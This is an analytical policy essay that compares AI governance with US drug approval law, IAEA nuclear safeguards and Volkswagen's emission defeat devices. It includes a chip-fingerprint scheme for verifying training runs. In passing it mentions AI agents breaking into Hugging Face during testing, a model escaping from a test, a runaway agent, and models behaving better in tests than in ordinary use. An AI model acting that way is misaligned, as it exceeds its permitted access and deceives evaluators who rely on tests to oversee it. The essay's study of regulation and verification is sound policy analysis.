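If the officials were right about Fable 5, the order did what a regulator of dangerous products should be able to do. It removed the model within hours, apparently before anyone had used the flaw to cause serious harm. None of the Californian, British or European bodies examined so far could have done that in June 2026, and a new statute would have taken months or years to pass. A White House official told Politico that the government used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic.

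Critics concede part of this. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The disagreement is mostly about how the government used its power and whom it singled out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

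The power is also narrower than it looked in June. Export law restricts access by foreigners, so Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving every American, including criminals. The bureau cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and the order had no evident bearing on the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

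The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for economic rules that presidents impose without going through Congress or the usual agency procedures. They consider such rules less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary regulations. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the Anthropic order, which they regard as adding to regulatory debt. The label fits only loosely, because a government department acted here under an act of Congress. But the criticism is apt, because the 2018 act exempts the bureau from most of the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, and Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. The administration also changed course within four months, from switching off a model to praising self-policing.

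Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order within hours, while smugglers have evaded a much clearer rule on chips for years. The difference has more to do with who had to comply than with how well the law fitted. Anthropic is a single, easily found American company that can't sustain a long fight with its own government. The chip rule has to bind resellers and shell companies in several countries, where American inspectors need local help. Anthropic's quick compliance and the chip smuggling are therefore both weak evidence of how well export law suits AI models and chips.

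The statute also allowed the bureau to act less secretly. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau could publish a control on models above a stated level of capability, using a temporary category it keeps for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know the threshold, and courts and legislators could examine the text. But in July a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, and Kessler answered that more regulation does not equate "to more national security".

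## Drug regulation in the United States, 1906 to 1962

The AI cases are too recent to show whether a better law would have solved the problem, but American drug regulation has a much longer record. Congress strengthened the drug law in 1938 and again in 1962. Both times, it acted after a disaster and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new power. Many people who call for prior approval of frontier models have the resulting system in mind.

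### What the 1906 act left out

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of adulterated or misbranded drugs. A drug was adulterated if it fell short of the official standard for its name, or of the strength or purity its seller claimed, and misbranded if its label was false or misleading. Federal officials could inspect products already on sale and remove illegal ones, but they had no veto over new drugs (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI*, 2024). Companies did not have to test a drug for safety.

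Even the ban on false labels was weak. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the ban did not cover false claims about what a medicine cured. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only if the seller intended to defraud. According to the FDA, the government later showed in court that Banbar, a supposed diabetes remedy, was worthless, but lost the case because it could not prove that intent. The federal hacking act may fail to cover OpenAI's agents for a similar reason.

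In 1902 Congress gave the government something like prior approval over vaccines, but in 1906 it chose not to extend this stronger approach to other medicines.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well against streptococcal infections as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the FDA's account of the episode, says that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The company then sent out 633 shipments.

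Akst reports in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* that the product killed 71 adults and 34 children. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

The first shipments went out in early September, but the FDA did not hear of any deaths until 14 October. When its inspectors reached the company, it had already asked more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without telling them it was deadly. The FDA made the company send a stronger warning and assigned 239 inspectors and chemists, practically its entire field force, to find the bottles. They checked 20,000 sales slips at one establishment. A salesman in Texas told them where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. A woman in East St. Louis said she had destroyed her bottle, but an inspector found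 it unbroken in an alley, with enough left to kill a child.

Massengill had made and distributed 240 gallons, and the searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint, or about 97.6 percent. The few gallons that people drank caused all the deaths. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the amount recovered at 228 gallons, but counts only up to the end of October.

The FDA had weak legal grounds for this effort. All 25 of its seizures were for misbranding, because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, later pleaded guilty to adulteration as well as misbranding, but under the 1906 act adulteration concerned whether a drug matched its standard, not whether it was dangerous.

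The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, an official notice, records a fine of $9,300 against Massengill, though other accounts put the total higher. The company also paid over half a million dollars in claims. Liability on that scale might deter a company that knows it is taking a risk, but Massengill had never run the tests that would have revealed this one. Its owner denied any responsibility and said that nobody at the company could have foreseen the results.

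This is a clear case of design mismatch. The FDA used nearly all its staff to enforce the law and recovered nearly all of the product, but more than 100 people still died. A larger force might have saved lives by finding some bottles sooner, but it could not have prevented the first deaths, because inspectors had no reason to look for the product until it had killed someone. A rule requiring the animal tests could have stopped the product before the first shipment.

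Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that the agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". An agency head's request for more power is usually weak evidence that the agency needs it, but Campbell was already asking before the disaster, and the grounds for the seizures support his complaint.

The pacing problem explains little of the failure. The poison was not a new invention, and by the 1930s many people saw that the 1906 act was obsolete. Ballentine reports that by 1937 Congress had resolved most of its disagreements about a replacement, but the bill had stalled. It passed in 1938.

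### Safety review and thalidomide

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. The agency then had up to 180 days to block the drug if the application did not adequately show that it was safe for its proposed use (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). If the FDA did nothing in that time, the company could sell the drug.

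In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The drug was already sold in Canada and 20 European and African countries, as Clarke reports in *50 Years Ago*. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier.

Kelsey noticed that the application relied on testimonials instead of clinical data. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, a Merrell executive pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits, but she kept asking for better evidence. Each time she judged the application incomplete, the company had to supply more evidence and the review period restarted. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug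 to severe birth defects.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. West Germany had less than a third of America's population, so at the German rate the United States would have had roughly 8,000.

The 1938 act made that difference possible but did not guarantee it. Canadian officials had let the same drug through, and a less stubborn American reviewer could have done so by missing the deadline. The outcome depended heavily on how carefully FDA staff used their power to refuse a drug.

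The American cases exposed another gap in the law, which barely regulated the experimental use of drugs. Merrell had given thalidomide to doctors for such use, so the drug reached patients even though the FDA never allowed its sale.

A bill to tighten the law was already before Congress. It had grown out of hearings on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, which Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959. Peltzman doubts that it would have passed without thalidomide. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA could order changes to clinical trials or stop them.

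| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials could act | After sale began | Before sale, for up to 180 days | Before sale, with no time limit, and during clinical trials |
| Who had to prove what | The government: adulteration or misbranding | The maker: safety | The maker: safety and efficacy |
| If officials did nothing | The drug stayed on sale | The drug went on sale | The drug stayed off the market |

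The thalidomide disaster led to the 1962 law, but the law's best-known requirement, proof of efficacy, would not have kept the drug out. Thalidomide was an effective sedative. The more relevant provision gave the FDA power over clinical trials, which it had lacked.

### The cost of delay

The main objection to prior approval is that it delays or prevents useful drugs, whose absence harms patients less visibly than a poisoning does. The economist Peltzman tried to measure that harm. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

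To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, N*, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. If N formulas already exist, the number of new ones in a year is

n = k(N* − N),

where k is the share of the gap that companies close each year. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated k at about two-thirds. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the amendments for the whole decline. A comparison with Britain pointed the same way. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

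A drop in new drugs hurts patients only if some of the missing drugs would have worked, so Peltzman compared the value of the effective drugs that patients lost with the money they saved on ineffective ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

Fifteen years of data is not much for a model like this, and the thalidomide scandal might have made drug companies more cautious even without a new law. The British comparison partly reduces the second concern, because thalidomide had harmed British families too.

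A stronger reply is that Peltzman measured the cost of the 1962 changes, not of prior approval in general. The FDA was already reviewing every new drug for safety when American companies were introducing 41.5 drugs a year. The paper also leaves out the amendments' effect on drug safety, which Peltzman discussed elsewhere, so the 5 to 10 percent figure excludes any disasters the amendments prevented.

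Prior approval also produces evidence that companies would not otherwise collect. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies run more tests because a regulator usually demands more proof than they would want for themselves. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA can get companies to run enormous trials when their sales depend on the results, but it struggles to get them to do smaller studies after approval.

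European governments, whose approval standards had long been easier, moved towards the American approach instead of competing to be more lenient. This is some evidence against the fear that strict approval in one country must lead to weaker rules elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that strict approval does more good than harm.

### Drug-style approval for frontier models

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that new AI models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House soon dropped the idea, and David Sacks said that the June executive order "expressly forbids" it, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). In October the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also compared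 AI to drugs, saying that AI companies should first have to convince a regulator, as drug makers do at a cost of about a billion dollars, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

The burden of proof is the part of drug law that transfers most easily to AI. Massengill could sell its elixir because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, and the company had no legal duty to find out. After 1938, a lack of evidence of safety was a reason to keep a drug off the market. A legislature could apply the same principle to AI. In Britain, for example, regulators have no power to block an AI system on those grounds.

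Legislators could also copy the practice of requiring evidence in stages. Companies test a drug on animals, then on small groups of people, and then on larger ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar sequence for AI, in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually get permission for some of them.

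The leading bills in Congress would not go that far. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a federal judge before halting a model (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Senate negotiators have also sought to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

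Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could go on sale if officials did nothing, as a drug could in 1937. But the bill would give officials much more information than the FDA had about the elixir. Large developers would have to assess catastrophic risks and undergo annual audits. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA makes a similar judgement about drugs, but an unfavourable judgement under the bill would not by itself stop a release.

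Approval may be harder to apply to AI models than to drugs. A drug is a specific molecule, so a trial of it remains informative as long as the molecule stays the same. But developers and their customers constantly modify AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. If every small change required approval, regulators would have far too much to review, but if none did, a developer could get a harmless version approved and then make it dangerous.

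A company also applies to sell a drug for a particular use, such as treating insomnia, so the FDA knows what benefits and side effects to look for. But a general AI model can draft letters, write software and plan a cyberattack. Approving an AI system for a narrow use, such as reading X-rays, is much more like approving a drug. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) accordingly makes separate recommendations for each layer of the supply chain.

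Testing is the harder problem. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the rate is probably lower. That inference relies on future patients resembling those in the trial. It fails for an AI model's safeguards because hackers will search for the one request in a million that gets past them and then share it. Models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

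Evaluators have improved their methods since Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, but regulators still have no agreed standard for approving a model. After the government restricted and then allowed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. An approval body without a standard could delay models for no good reason, or approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence in them.

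Delay would also take up a larger share of an AI product's useful life. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* estimates that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A six-month review would use up 40 to 60 percent of that time, and the 30 days in the June executive order would use up 7 to 10 percent. A regulator could reduce the delay by reviewing evidence while the developer is still testing its model.

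Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics made after 1906. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as incident reporting, but recognise that this is dangerous because the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. Congress could learn from the elixir because the damage stopped once inspectors had found the bottles.

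Drug law offers a precedent for addressing harm that occurs before a product goes on sale, the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The 1938 act required review of drugs before sale but neglected experiments, and the 1962 amendments corrected this after thalidomide. An approval requirement that applied only to sales would not have covered the unreleased prototype that led the attack. AI may need even earlier controls than drugs do. An abandoned drug is usually harmless, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it, or the model could escape from a test. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) therefore describes a system in which developers would have to make a case for a model's safety before building it.

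The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would cover development and internal use, but officials could use them only if they knew about the danger. Nobody in government seems to have known about it before the break-in. An outside organisation with the access the bill requires might have noticed the agents' activity in time if it had been watching the right test.

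## Nuclear safeguards: undeclared sites and unanswered violations

Many people who want an international regulator for AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency, which reports to the United Nations, checks that countries do not use civil nuclear programmes to make weapons. Its job is harder than the FDA's, because a drug company has to go to the FDA to sell its product, while a government that wants a nuclear weapon has every reason to avoid inspectors. In Iraq, the IAEA failed mostly because its inspections did not reach the right places. In North Korea, it found the violation, but governments did not stop it.

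### How safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts "safeguards", the IAEA's checks on its nuclear material. The checks follow a standard agreement from the early 1970s:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that hold it.
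2. It keeps accounts of the material and reports changes.
3. Inspectors visit the plants, weigh and sample the material, and compare the results with the accounts. They leave cameras and seals behind to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The agency's director general reports problems to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
5. If the board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. That takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its permanent members, which are the same five nuclear-weapon states.

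The accounting in the third step is simple. Call the amount at the start of a period B, receipts R, shipments S, and the amount measured at the end E. The material unaccounted for, M, is

M = B + R − S − E.

A plant that starts with 200 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg should have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure 248 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a theft or a measurement error. Errors matter more in a large plant. If a plant handled 5,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, 50 kg could disappear without the accounts showing it. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Because the accounts could miss more than that, inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

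The formula works only for declared material. Uranium that never enters the accounts adds nothing to B, R, S or E, so M stays at zero however much of it there is.

### Iraq: a programme outside the accounts

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement from 1972, and its declared material passed inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme. It had gone "virtually undetected" during annual inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Some of the work was done in buildings that inspectors did not enter at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre they visited regularly.

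The agreement did not require inspectors to ignore undeclared sites. Iraq's version, which the IAEA published, covered "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities and gave the agency the right and duty to check it. When governments negotiated the standard text, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that a state reported. They also allowed "special inspections" elsewhere if a state's information was inadequate.

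In practice, for 20 years the agency looked for problems only at declared plants. The rules for routine inspections encouraged this by restricting inspectors to agreed points inside those plants and capping the number of visits. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had feared that more intrusive inspections would expose commercial secrets. Inspectors also had little idea where else to look. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the board in December 1991 that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly and would need outside information, including from governments' intelligence services.

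The reforms that followed are unusually good evidence about the cause, because the IAEA explains which improvements it could make under the old agreements and which needed new legal authority. Under the old agreements it could, for example, assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant. It could have done so years earlier, so this part of the failure was non-enforcement. The improvements that needed new authority went into the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997. Those improvements addressed the design mismatch, which was probably the larger part of the failure. A power to make special inspections is of little use without clues about where to inspect, and the old agreements gave the agency few ways to get them.

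A state that accepts the protocol must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and its nuclear-related trade. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes this as a shift from counting known material to building a full picture of a state's nuclear activities. The IAEA says that when the protocol is fully in force, it can draw conclusions about whether a country has undeclared material as well as whether declared material is missing.

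The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. By 2017, 148 countries had signed one (Congressional Research Service, 2017), but a government with something to hide can refuse to sign or stop applying it.

Wider powers did help in Iraq. Inspectors returned in late 2002 with strong rights of access from the Security Council and reported early the next year finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

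### North Korea: detection without prevention

Inspectors caught North Korea under the old agreement, before the Additional Protocol existed. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Satellite images from a member government pointed to two undeclared sites, where waste might show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA's board demanded access on 25 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 1 April, less than a year after North Korea submitted its first declaration, the board reported the country to the Security Council.

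The Council had the legal power to impose sanctions but only urged North Korea to cooperate. China, which has a veto, opposed anything stronger. North Korea had already announced in March that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Council again, and the Council imposed no penalty. In October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first report, North Korea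 tested a nuclear weapon.

The North Korean case is mainly one of non-enforcement. By 1993 governments knew enough to act and had the legal means, so more inspectors would have made little difference. But acting would have been dangerous, since North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and the 1994 agreement did at least delay the programme.

The treaty's design also helped North Korea. A member can leave on three months' notice and keep the nuclear plants and expertise it acquired while it belonged. Penalties depend on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which often support opposite sides in a dispute. A larger IAEA budget would not change the withdrawal terms or who decides on penalties.

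### Iran: a disputed case

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites in Iran, at Natanz and Arak, that the government had not declared. Building the Natanz enrichment plant in secret did not clearly break the rules, because the version Iran then followed normally required a state to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Most countries had already accepted a stricter rule that closes this coverage gap by requiring the design as soon as a government decides to build. But inspectors soon found that Iran had also violated its safeguards agreement by enriching uranium and separating plutonium without declaring either activity.

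The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions over the next four years, several of which imposed sanctions. Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Still, the sanctions probably helped bring about a 2015 deal in which Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to apply the Additional Protocol.

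The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors used the protocol to visit three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the four sites it had investigated were part of a secret, structured nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). The new powers therefore let inspectors detect work they had missed under the old ones, though well over a decade after it had ended.

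By then the deal had collapsed. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium by June 2025. Iran replied, correctly, that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent and that inspectors were monitoring the stockpile. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. But the stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the benchmark amount for one bomb. A treaty that allows a country to accumulate that much and then leave at three months' notice has a serious coverage gap.

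On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that inspectors' only recent access had been to the Bushehr power station and that the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

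Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance. The attacks cannot explain the board's original finding, which predates them and concerned older activities. Iran attributes the uranium traces to sabotage. Its argument is stronger for the bombed plants, which it says inspectors cannot enter safely. But Iran also shut inspectors out of ten facilities away from Bushehr that the 2025 strikes had not damaged, although by 2026 the new war gave it another reason to keep them closed.

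The board waited 15 months after its finding before reporting Iran to the Security Council. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but it put off the step three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to three to report Iran. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The older UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

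Two months later, little had changed. In November the agency suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At a board meeting on 19 November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports.

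Iran has still not reopened the plants to inspectors, despite sanctions and two bombing campaigns. Under the counterfactual test, this does not by itself show that the rules are to blame, because the bombing was not enforcement of the safeguards agreement. The bombing also left inspectors not knowing where the uranium was. Before June 2025, the main weaknesses were what the treaty allowed and what the Security Council was willing to do. Since then, the IAEA has also lacked the basic information its inspections used to provide.

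### What an IAEA for AI would count

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for superintelligent AI. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, ranging from scientific panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. Robinson and Üzümcü argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons, and must now do the same for AI.

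An inspectorate needs something to inspect, and AI offers nothing quite like uranium.

| Object | How inspectors could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Weighing and chemical analysis | Undeclared material |
| AI chips | Serial numbers and visits to data centres | Chips that are missing from the register |
| Training runs | Records from chips, electricity use, developers' logs | The same chips also do ordinary work |
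| Model weights | No reliable way to count copies | Perfect copies cost almost nothing |

Model weights are the worst candidate for nuclear-style safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Unlike uranium, weights can be copied, so an inspector who finds a model in one data centre learns nothing about how many copies exist elsewhere. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

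Defenders of verification have a good answer, which is to inspect computing power before the weights exist. Suppose a treaty limits training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed is then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

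With servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. They come from very few manufacturers, so a register could track each one from the factory. A training run of that size would be harder to hide than a laboratory, though not necessarily than a centrifuge plant.

Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are processing, and that the developer keep enough records to show which training run produced those weights. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips in a data centre and inspectors checked 50 at random, the chance of missing it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The fingerprints would not reveal the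 weights, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets that constrained nuclear inspectors in the 1970s.

But that 0.5 percent applies only to data centres that inspectors know about, so the method would miss undeclared ones, as the accounts in Iraq missed undeclared sites. The register would also be missing some chips from the start. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 20 such runs at once. Chips already in use would need new software or hardware to produce fingerprints that inspectors could trust.

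The threshold would also soon become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model every year, a model that required 32,000 chips would require only 8,000 two years later. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink nearly that fast. Verifying computing power could therefore work for the largest training runs if governments began registering chips soon and kept lowering the threshold, but inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller operations.

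Counting chips would also miss some of the harm. An inspector could have confirmed every chip OpenAI owned in July 2026 without learning that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, because the danger came from how OpenAI tested its models. To detect the break-in, the inspector would have needed access to the company's logs and staff.

### Who would sign, and who would punish

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, voluntarily accept inspections of some civil sites. In AI they are the two countries that most need inspecting, so an AI treaty would have to make inspections mandatory for them, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do.

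Chatham House, a British think tank, sees little prospect of this now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Verification that relied on fingerprints might ease China's objection, but it would not give the United States an incentive to agree. Chatham House expects a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis, when inaction is worse for governments than cooperation.

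Private companies also hold most of the relevant information. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to pass laws that make its developers keep records and admit inspectors. The IAEA relies on similar national laws, but governments own or closely license most nuclear plants and have much less control over AI companies.

The comparison between nuclear safeguards and AI governance is weakest on punishment. If an AI agency reported the United States or China to the Security Council, the accused government could veto any penalty against itself, whereas North Korea and Iran needed a permanent member to use its veto for them.

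Some proposals bypass the Council by making access to the technology depend on compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. This could be effective against most countries, because few can make such chips. It would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design them, and it would give China another reason to make its own.

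Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, also sees little hope of a binding treaty between the two powers for now. He proposes an international standards body that would assess whether governments regulate their AI developers properly, without placing inspectors in companies. His examples include the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publicly lists governments with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Members of the AI body would trade AI technology only with countries that met its standards.

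Governments could set up such a body in months, and no country could veto its lists. But it would depend on national regulators, so it would share any design mismatch or non-enforcement problems they have. It is also unclear whether other countries would stop buying American AI if the body listed the United States.

The United States and China have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). American and Chinese experts had asked for somewhat more, including a military hotline and a ban on AI that attacks nuclear command systems on its own, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports. A hotline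 could help one government explain that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack, provided the developer had told officials about the escape.

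## Diesel emissions: similar bans, different enforcement in Europe and the United States

Unlike a government, which can leave a treaty, a car maker has to obey the law wherever it sells cars. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with illegal software in both Europe and the United States. The two bans on this software were very similar, but the authorities enforced them very differently, so the case comes close to a natural experiment on enforcement.

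The software was a defeat device, which lowers a car's emissions during an official test and lets them rise on the road. The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that worsen asthma and other lung diseases.

### The two bans

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) bans any element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and uses them to weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. The American definition uses much of the same wording.

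The exemptions are nearly the same too. Both laws allow a device that protects against damage or accidents, one that works only while the engine is starting, and one that operates in conditions the official test already includes. The American rules add a fourth exemption for emergency vehicles, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. None of these exemptions covered software that recognised a test.

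The rules around the bans differed more. According to Défense Terre's legal note *Strengthening the Regulation of Defeat Devices in the European Union* (2016), the United States had for decades required manufacturers to list and justify every device that altered a car's emission controls. The EU did not explicitly require such a list until 2016. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also stated in published guidance that manufacturers could not use the engine-protection exemption to excuse a poorly designed engine. European authorities had no such guidance, and some manufacturers used the exemption freely. Renault admitted weakening its controls below 17°C and BMW below 10°C, temperatures that are common in much of Europe.

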